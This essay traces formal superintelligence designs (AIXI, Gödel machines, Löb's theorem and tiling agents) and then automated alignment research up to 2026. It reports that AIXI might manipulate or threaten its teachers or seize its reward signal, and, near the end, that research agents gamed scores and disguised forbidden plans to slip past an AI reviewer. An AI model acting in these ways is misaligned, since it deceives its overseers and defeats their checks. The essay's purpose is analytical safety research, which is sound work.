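In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky told Hal Finney that if people could say exactly what a superintelligence is, they could build one. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave an exact, one-line definition of a superintelligent agent, but nobody can build it. Hutter, who later named the agent AIXI, argued that no agent can be more intelligent if it starts without special knowledge of its surroundings.

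AIXI is the strongest evidence that people can specify a profoundly transhuman machine. But it covers only the last stage, because it has no earlier versions and never changes its own program. Other researchers specified the step from one machine to the next equally exactly, and looked for conditions under which a machine could trust a successor smarter than itself. Yudkowsky's and Goertzel's plans both depend on that step.

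### AIXI in one line

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, asks what would remain of the AI problem if computing power were unlimited. A program could easily play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end, but driving a car would still be a problem because nobody has defined that task exactly. Hutter offered AIXI as an exact definition of intelligence in general.

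In his model, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible up to some final turn, called the horizon. If it knew which program runs the environment, it could simply try out every policy on that program and keep the best. AIXI doesn't know, so it considers every program that might be the right one:

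next action = argmax over y of [ max over p of Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q) ]

Each q is a program that could be running the environment. The sum (Σ) includes only programs that would have produced everything AIXI has perceived so far, given its actions. AIXI learns by dropping programs whose output doesn't match what it perceives.

AIXI weights each program q by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more. Hutter took this idea from Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theory of prediction.

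V(p, q) is the total reward the agent would collect from now until the horizon if it followed policy p in environment q. A policy specifies a response to every possible perception, so it can include plans such as "try the door, and if it is locked, go round the back". For each next action y, AIXI finds the best policy that begins with y. "Argmax" then picks the action whose best policy has the highest weighted reward.

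Suppose only two programs still fit what AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80 percent likely. Going left earns 10 points if the shorter program is correct, going right earns 50 if the longer one is correct, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The expected rewards are 8 points for left and 10 for right, so AIXI goes right, although it will probably get nothing.

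### What Hutter proved and what he only claimed

Hutter proved that if the environment follows a computable probability distribution, AIXI's probabilities for its next perception converge to the true ones. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good actions, because an agent can predict the results of everything it does and never discover a better action that it hasn't tried.

Hutter used a simple example to show that no agent can succeed in every environment. There are two possible worlds, and the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. In the first world, action 0 leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and action 1 leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the second world, the two actions are swapped. The agent does not know which world it is in, and whichever action it chooses leads to hell in one of them.

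In a second example, one output out of N earns a reward and all the others earn nothing, as with a password. An agent may have to make N − 1 wrong guesses, which is more than a million for a 20-bit password. AIXI does no better than any other agent, because it learns nothing from a wrong guess except that the guess is wrong.

AIXI is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If there are only two possible environments, one that rewards choosing 0 and one that rewards choosing 1, then an agent that always chooses 0 and an agent that always chooses 1 are both Pareto optimal.

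People usually remember AIXI as universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn significantly faster. Hutter labelled this a claim and wrote that he expected it to be true. He also defined an ordering of agents by intelligence, but it uses the same weighted reward that AIXI maximises, so AIXI comes first by definition.

The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. This choice could matter a great deal, although Hutter regarded it as an unimportant detail. A contrived language might have a very short program for a world in which every untried action leads to hell, and AIXI might then never try anything new.

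### The cost of computing it

No computer can calculate AIXI's next action. Some programs run for a long time before producing output and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell them apart. A computer could approximate AIXI's sum over programs by running more of them for longer, but it could never confirm that its current answer was final. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

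He therefore designed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXItl. It considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per turn. Every program has to output an estimate of its future reward along with each action. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Before the first turn, it generates every possible proof up to a fixed length. It keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their reward.
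2. It discards programs longer than *l* bits.
3. On each turn, it runs all the remaining programs for up to *t* steps each.
4. It takes the action suggested by the program with the highest estimate.

The first step prevents a bad program from taking control by producing inflated estimates. Hutter proved that, with this step, AIXItl does at least as well as every program within the limits that has the required proof, as measured by the rewards the programs can justify.

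There are about 2^l programs to run, so each turn takes on the order of *t* · 2^l steps. At *l* = 1,000, 2^l is about 10^301. A thousand bits hold only 125 characters of ordinary text. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had run a billion billion programs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have finished fewer than 10^116 programs, a negligible part of a single turn. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more bits. To be sure of matching a neural network with a billion weights of 16 bits each, *l* would have to be about 16 billion, unless the network could be compressed.

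The search for proofs takes even more computation, although the machine does it only once. The number of steps grows as l² × 2^l, where l is the proof length in bits, and proofs are usually much longer than the programs they describe. For proofs of 10,000 bits, this is about 10^3018 steps.

The guarantee also has gaps. It doesn't cover programs that act well but cannot justify their estimates. Programs must also continue from where the previous winner left off, which Hutter compared to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

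### What the equation leaves open

AIXI maximises reward, but somebody else has to decide what earns it. Hutter expected people to do this, as the part of the environment that tells the agent what is good and what is wrong. Designers would therefore still have to choose the AI's goal, the problem that occupied Yudkowsky and Goertzel, and they would have to express their answer as a single reward number each turn.

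Hutter recognized that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers, which he considered a problem for any machine more intelligent than people. If there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might interfere with the reward signal directly. He thought it would probably resist doing so, because this was unlikely to help it survive, and compared it to people who avoid hard drugs.

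The comparison is doubtful. People avoid drugs partly because addiction would ruin other things they care about, while AIXI only maximizes its reward signal. If AIXI could take control of the signal and protect the equipment that delivers it, it would survive and receive the maximum reward.

Designers also have to choose the horizon, which Hutter considered the only important choice in the model. An agent with a short horizon takes whatever it can get immediately, while one with a very long horizon may spend most of its time preparing.

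Another gap is that AIXI isn't part of the world it acts on. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are separate machines that exchange only actions and perceptions, and neither can access the other's memory. A real computer sits inside its environment, where someone can unplug it, copy it or change its program. AIXI cannot represent this situation because it models only computable environments, and an environment that contained AIXI would not be computable.

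Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, called this "a pretty fundamental flaw", since the real world may contain other agents that are equally powerful. All three worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They fixed it with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. Such a device normally leads to a contradiction, because a program could ask it, "Will I output 1?" and then do the opposite of the answer. A reflective oracle answers such questions at random, so the program outputs 1 half the time, and a forecast of 50 percent is correct. Agents with this oracle can reason about equally powerful agents, but no computer can implement the oracle either.

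Hutter described a more practical consequence of having a body. A robot that starts without any knowledge may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, and then stop for good. It can't learn from this afterwards, so its designers have to build in some ability to look after itself, much as evolution gave animals reflexes. This requires knowledge that Hutter deliberately left out of the equation.

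### Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at the same Swiss institute as Hutter, specified how a machine should change rather than what it should finally become. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a seed AI that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and costs, and whatever the designers know about the environment. It tests candidate rewrites, each paired with a possible proof, until it proves that making a rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace all of the software, including the proof searcher.

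"Leaving the software as it is" includes continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would gain 5 units of utility, but further searching would find one with a net gain of 8. The machine cannot prove that it should make the first rewrite now, because waiting is better. From this, Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal relative to its axioms and utility function. The machine could also remove inefficiencies in its own method if it proved that doing so helps, whereas AIXItl's computation time includes the factor 2^l on every turn.

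Schmidhuber's plan specifies the goal precisely, but in terms of the machine's inputs. In one of his sample axioms, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Each rewrite of the machine's code must then provably improve the expected reward computed from those bits, whatever sets them. If the designers meant the bits to indicate that a patient has recovered, the axioms don't include that meaning.

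The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A Gödel machine therefore has to ignore some useful rewrites because it cannot prove that they are useful. This did not worry Schmidhuber, who wrote that people cannot do much in such cases either. But engineers often adopt changes they cannot prove useful, because they have tried them and found that they work.

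### Löb's theorem and the successor

A rewrite that replaces a Gödel machine's proof searcher is especially hard to approve, because the machine has to trust conclusions that the new searcher hasn't reached yet. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of a very similar agent, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

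The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a set of axioms and rules that is rich enough for arithmetic, and write □S for "T proves S". Then:

If T proves (□S → S), then T proves S.

The part in brackets means "if T proves S, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for statements S that it already proves. For example, if T proved "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot prove this statement about its own reliability.

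The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that T proves □S → S.

1. Gödel's methods give a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S".
2. If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because it can check its own proofs. Together these give S. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □S.
3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □L → S.
4. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
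5. T therefore proves □L, and by step 3 it proves S.

Suppose agent A wants to build agent B. Both reason in T, and B acts only after proving its action safe. A can easily show that B will have proved each of its actions safe. To conclude that the actions are safe, A must also prove, for every action B might take, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe without B.

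LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls A's inability to form this kind of trust the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle arises even if B is no more intelligent, since A cannot approve an exact copy of itself, or even its own future decisions. Limiting computing power doesn't remove the obstacle, because a version of the theorem also holds for machines that can only search for proofs up to a certain length.

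### Approving actions nobody can foresee

If A knew exactly what B would do, it could avoid the problem by checking each action separately. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (January 2015), explain that A usually can't know this, because an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They called this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge. It is the chess argument from the 1998 debate, with a machine making the prediction instead of a person. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Vingean reflection* turns the principle into a rule that A may refer to B's actions only in general statements, such as "every action that B takes is safe".

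A chess player reasons in this way when she decides to think for another minute without knowing what move she will find. The usual mathematical model of a rational agent does not allow for this. For each possible action, the agent multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability and adds the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. In the textbook version, the agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If it has B's code, it already knows what B will do, so it gains nothing from B's intelligence.

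Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs, since a proof can cover all of B's actions without listing them. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

One partial solution is for each successor to use a weaker set of axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉, which can trust one that uses T₉₈. After 100 generations, the last machine uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor. Each machine also has weaker axioms than its maker, even though the goal is to build towards superintelligence.

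Other solutions let the series continue forever but may run into the "procrastination paradox". Suppose the agents must ensure that someone presses a button, and it doesn't matter when. The first agent proves that its successor will ensure this, so it doesn't press the button itself. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it. If the value of pressing the button falls by 10 percent with each generation, the first agent does better by pressing it immediately. But an agent that discounts all outcomes at this rate gives anything 50 generations away only about half a percent of its full value.

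*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, written by a participant after a summer workshop at MIRI, calls the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory". These solutions handled both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, which made their remaining flaws harder to see.

A more natural way around the Löbian obstacle is to give up certainty. A can believe that B's conclusions are 99.9 percent likely to be true without proving that they always are. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents tile, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen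 before seeing its evidence.

Even a small chance of error per rewrite adds up if the machine rewrites itself many times. If each step is 99.9 percent reliable and errors are independent, 1,000 steps have only a 37 percent chance of containing no error. To keep the total risk to 1 percent over a billion rewrites, the error rate must be no more than about one in 100 billion per rewrite. This is a good reason to want proofs, at least for the parts of the machine that hold its goal.

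### Coding agents that test their changes

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a machine that rewrites itself but replaces the proofs with tests. The paper argues that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, an extra tool for running tests may help an agent built on one language model but confuse an agent built on another.

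Their system starts with a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It repeats the following cycle 80 times:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement, and edits its own code to add it.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

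The agents improved their editing tool so that it could replace specific pieces of text instead of rewriting whole files. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one. Zhang and colleagues measured progress with two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and checked whether the improvements carried over to other models and tasks:

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
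|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the original model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, with the original model (o3-mini) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The transfer results suggest that the agents learned more than the peculiarities of one test. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes and never got better at making them. This version progressed at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This is some evidence that improvements in the full system led to further improvements, as Yudkowsky's plans required.

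The best SWE-bench agent had ancestors that scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. Zhang and colleagues found that without an archive, one bad change made later progress harder.

The system never changes its language model, its tests, or the procedure for choosing agents, so people keep control of the goal and the tests while the machine modifies part of the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues expected the fixed language model to limit progress. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

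Their key assumption is that an agent that scores better on programming tasks is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because self-improvement here is a programming task, but we can infer little from it about abilities outside programming.

Tests also give much weaker assurance than proofs. Zhang and colleagues tried their strongest SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks. An agent that does nothing disastrous in 200 tasks could still have a true disaster rate as high as about 1.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, and that limit applies only to tasks similar to those tested. The team warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the process could make misalignment worse from one generation to the next. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and reported no sign of harmful behaviour.

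*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a July 2026 survey, covers several related systems. Gödel Agent, which preceded Zhang and colleagues' system, changes its own code while running. Live-SWE-Agent creates and improves its tools during a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by the performance of all their descendants. This criterion is closer to Schmidhuber's original rule, because the value of a rewrite in his machine includes the later rewrites it makes possible.

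Designers can also combine proofs with testing. A language model can propose a change with a proof that the change preserves certain properties, and a small, fixed program can check the proof. Because the checker never changes, no machine has to approve a new proof system, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. But the checker protects only properties that someone has written down, and it cannot improve along with the rest of the system.

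### The use of a design nobody can build

Hutter acknowledged that he seemed to have moved the AI problem "to a different level" without offering a practical solution. In his defence, he said that he had reduced it to questions about computation, and that an uncomputable theory can still be a great step forward. Solomonoff's theory of prediction is also uncomputable, but researchers scaled it down to the minimum description length principle, a practical rule for choosing the statistical model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Chess programs similarly scale down a search through every possible game.

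But AIXI may not scale down in the same way. Hutter thought that removing the factor 2^l without losing generality would almost certainly be very difficult. He also considered whether evolution had used its enormous computing power to discover useful information and store it in our genes. If intelligence depends on such information, nobody can derive an efficient machine from a short definition. Today's large neural networks give this idea some support, because their developers can describe the training procedure briefly, but most of the networks' ability comes from vast amounts of human writing and computation.

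Exact specifications are more useful for finding mistakes in other plans. AIXI tops Hutter's ranking of intelligence and might still seize the reward signal, so designers cannot count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand what they meant by a reward and act accordingly, as some people hope. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found a gap in the plan to require a safety proof before every rewrite. They found it mathematically, before anyone had built a machine it could affect.

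It is less clear how much these findings help with current systems. A trained network has no list of axioms, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from approving a successor, but the work on tiling agents gives people no reason to trust that approval. Its developers have to test the successor by running it, as Zhang and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues could rely on a benchmark because a computer can check whether a program works, but nobody has a comparable benchmark for whether a successor still has the goal its makers intended.

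## Designing only the machine that designs the next one: automated alignment research, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, several AI researchers have proposed leaving the alignment of profoundly transhuman machines to earlier machines. People would first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that researches how to align AI systems, including ones more capable than itself. It would help them align the next model, which would help with the one after it, and people would hand over more of the work each time. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to join its design team by rewriting its own code, whereas an automated alignment researcher would work on its successor's training and on the evidence that the successor is safe.

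### A minimal viable product for alignment

In March 2022, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, used his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, to propose a minimal viable product for alignment. In business, the term means the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Leike's version would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He pointed out that people can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and alignment may not be one they can solve permanently. Building an AI system that extends the range of problems people can solve is a less ambitious target and might still lead to the full solution.

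Leike's design target is a human-equivalent machine, because an AI that helps with alignment research does not have to be smarter than the best human experts. It can work faster than people and try more things at once. It does not have to be fully aligned either, because it can do research without access to the internet or the physical world, and is useful even if it reports only some of what it knows. Leike thought his field had more promising ideas than people to pursue them. With such a machine, an organisation could get more research done by buying more computing power.

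The plan relies on the claim that judging an idea is often easier than having it. Leike added that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal from a machine, even with AI assistance, they will have the same trouble with proposals from other people. This is a fair point about any single proposal, but a machine can produce a great many. Leike asked what the best of a million ideas from a future language model would look like. Suppose that 100 of the million are right, and that reviewers accept all of those but also one in every thousand wrong ideas. They will accept about 1,100 ideas, of which 9 percent are right. Reviewers who are accurate enough for a small human field may therefore not be accurate enough to review ideas produced on this scale.

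Leike also warned that automating alignment research might speed up AI progress more than alignment. Most empirical alignment work resembles ordinary machine learning research, so a machine that can do alignment research can probably do machine learning research too. He thought developers would automate machine learning research anyway, in which case automating alignment research would not change the overall pace. That is a reason to think the plan does little harm, but it does not assure that the alignment research will finish in time.

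### OpenAI's four-year programme

OpenAI adopted the plan on 5 July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. It focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because it was unsure how fast AI would develop and wanted to prepare for the harder case.

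The announcement described the first automated researcher in much more detail than superintelligence itself. The team planned to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge by using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model generalises from tasks that people can supervise to tasks that they cannot. To validate the result, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to confirm that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

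A footnote defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. It is hard to think of a better test, since nobody can measure the alignment of a superintelligence directly. But the test is only as reliable as the experts' judgment, and later critics concentrated on this point.

In 2023, OpenAI promised the programme 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date". This amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, the share would have fallen to 1.25 percent after four years.

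Leike said in an interview that year that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and didn't think anyone did. He thought it was enough to solve the easier problem of aligning the next generation. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarizes the plan and describes the machine as a "trustworthy" human-level alignment researcher. Much of the difficulty is in making it trustworthy. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the money and attention but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

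The programme lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike, who moved to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team had not built its automated alignment researcher, so its end is better evidence of the company's priorities than of whether the plan can work.

### Weak models as teachers of strong ones

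The programme's best-known result came from an experiment on supervision. People train chatbots mainly by rating their answers, which works as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. They had no superhuman model, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman machine.

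For each task, they did the following:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of these labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. They called this the ceiling.

They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

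PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60 percent of questions correctly, the student it trains answers 72 percent, and the ceiling is 80 percent. The student has gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so the PGR is 12/20, or 60 percent. A student that only copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would have a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues explained the student's ability to outperform its only supervisor by its earlier training. A large model has already been trained on a great deal of text and may be able to classify film reviews as positive or negative, so the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which task to perform. If the labels are mostly right, the student can learn the intended task from them and still perform it better than the supervisor did.

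The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. Results varied greatly by task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense | Above 20% even for very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
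| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, and above 40% when the gap was small | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the human preferences |

The preference task had the worst results, and it matters most for alignment because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

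The chess experiment is a direct test of co-design in stages. A small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, and so on through two intermediate sizes to the largest. Accuracy kept rising as the gap between the smallest and largest models widened, whereas it stopped improving when the smallest taught the largest directly. The same method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on preferences. Intermediate systems therefore help when the size of the gap is the problem, but Burns and colleagues did not think they would be enough on their own.

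The comparison with people supervising a superhuman machine has weaknesses, most of which make the results look too good. A future model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be excellent at predicting what a person would say, so if people train it on their own judgements, it may learn to reproduce their errors too. GPT-4 had no such practice at imitating small models. It had also probably read human answers to many of the test questions, whereas a future model will have no superhuman answers to learn from.

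Burns and colleagues also knew the correct answers, which are needed to calculate a PGR. On the language tasks, students often got better at first and then worse as they began to copy their supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, but the researchers could find that moment only by using the correct answers.

### Later work on the same problem

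*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on a student's errors and traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. To succeed, the student needs a well-calibrated supervisor, one that is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident, for example, and it should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

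Under certain assumptions, the student's error is also lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the two differ by 0.10 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.20. The assumptions matter because a confused student also disagrees with its supervisor.

By 2026 AI agents were working on such problems themselves. According to gentic.news, which summarises Anthropic's account of the research, agents using Anthropic's Claude models recovered 97 percent of a performance gap in a safety project, while two human researchers recovered about 23 percent. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but if the figures are right, the agents did better than the researchers at improving a score that people had defined.

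### From research intern to automated researcher

OpenAI now aims at a more general machine. In a livestream in autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the first target met. The company defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

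In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher. Its target for 2028 is an automated AI researcher, which it says "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It can, but the same machine can also make models more capable, and the danger Leike raised now applies to the target itself. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot assume safety research will keep pace.

The specification of the intern is reasonably clear, since it covers the type of task, its length and the degree of supervision. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI per day at public prices. These figures measure effort, and OpenAI warns that such data are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

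Its figures show that the agents still often need human help on longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents mostly wrote code, monitored experiments and solved technical problems, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

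Anthropic published a comparable measure eleven days later. Its index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4 an AI system "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

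Anthropic built the index from internal work records, which are better evidence than staff impressions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. METR recommended a larger sample and other sources of evidence, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that research could speed up a great deal before it was fully automated. The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months supports that objection, although a given share of the work may not produce an equal share of the progress.

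In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12 percent. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the company classified work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally, so the true shares may be higher. Even so, most of the computing power for AI-run research went to making AI more capable, as Leike had feared in 2022.

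Both companies leave the choice of problems to people. Anthropic compares Claude's progress to a career, in which a new employee fixes a specified fault, a more experienced one designs an approach to a given goal, and a senior one decides which problems are worth working on. There is some evidence of progress towards the senior role. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared a model's choice of the next step in a research session with a person's, and the best model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But choosing the next step is much easier than choosing a research programme.

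An outside check in July 2026 was less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that an agent can carry out a project competently and still produce research an expert would not accept.

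### Ten alignment failures that people can measure

A month later, a group with members at Anthropic tested agents on alignment research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten common faults, including deception, flattery, social bias and obeying disguised harmful requests. All ten already have public benchmarks. Kirchner had also worked on the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI.

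Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a table of results so far, then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing its results. A second AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that broke the rules. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored the model. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

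The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap between the starting model and a perfect result that training closes. A model that improves from honest in 40 percent of cases to 70 percent has closed 30 of 60 points, for a score of 0.5. This resembles the PGR but uses perfection as the ceiling. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent gained nothing by improving on two benchmarks if it made no progress on the third.

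The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Tests with Petri, a separate program designed to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations, showed improvement in almost every case. Success on unseen tests makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to satisfy particular benchmarks.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The setup favored the agents, because the people submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while each agent result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents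 that chose their own direction.

The rules forbade copying from a stronger model, and most methods trained the small model on a selection of its own outputs. This fits Burns and colleagues' 2023 explanation that a model often already has the needed ability and training only has to bring it out.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 158 on a general capability index, compared with Sonnet's 156. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version reached an alignment score of 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet's solution needed only about 2,400 training examples.

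This is the closest anyone has come to the step that Leike proposed, but it is a small step, because the two models were nearly equal and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. This experiment also used Petri as both the target and the measure, whereas the main experiments used it as an independent test.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, an agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. But the 2.4 percent includes only cheating that the monitors detected, and the monitor that confirmed each case ran on the same Claude model as the agents. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying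 hard to avoid detection.

People chose the faults, the benchmarks and the rules, while the machine looked for the mechanism, much as Yudkowsky had expected of a weak seed AI. The method requires a way to measure each fault. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has no target to work towards if a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that such a fault might be minor in one model and dangerous in the next.

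### Whether the helper has to be aligned already

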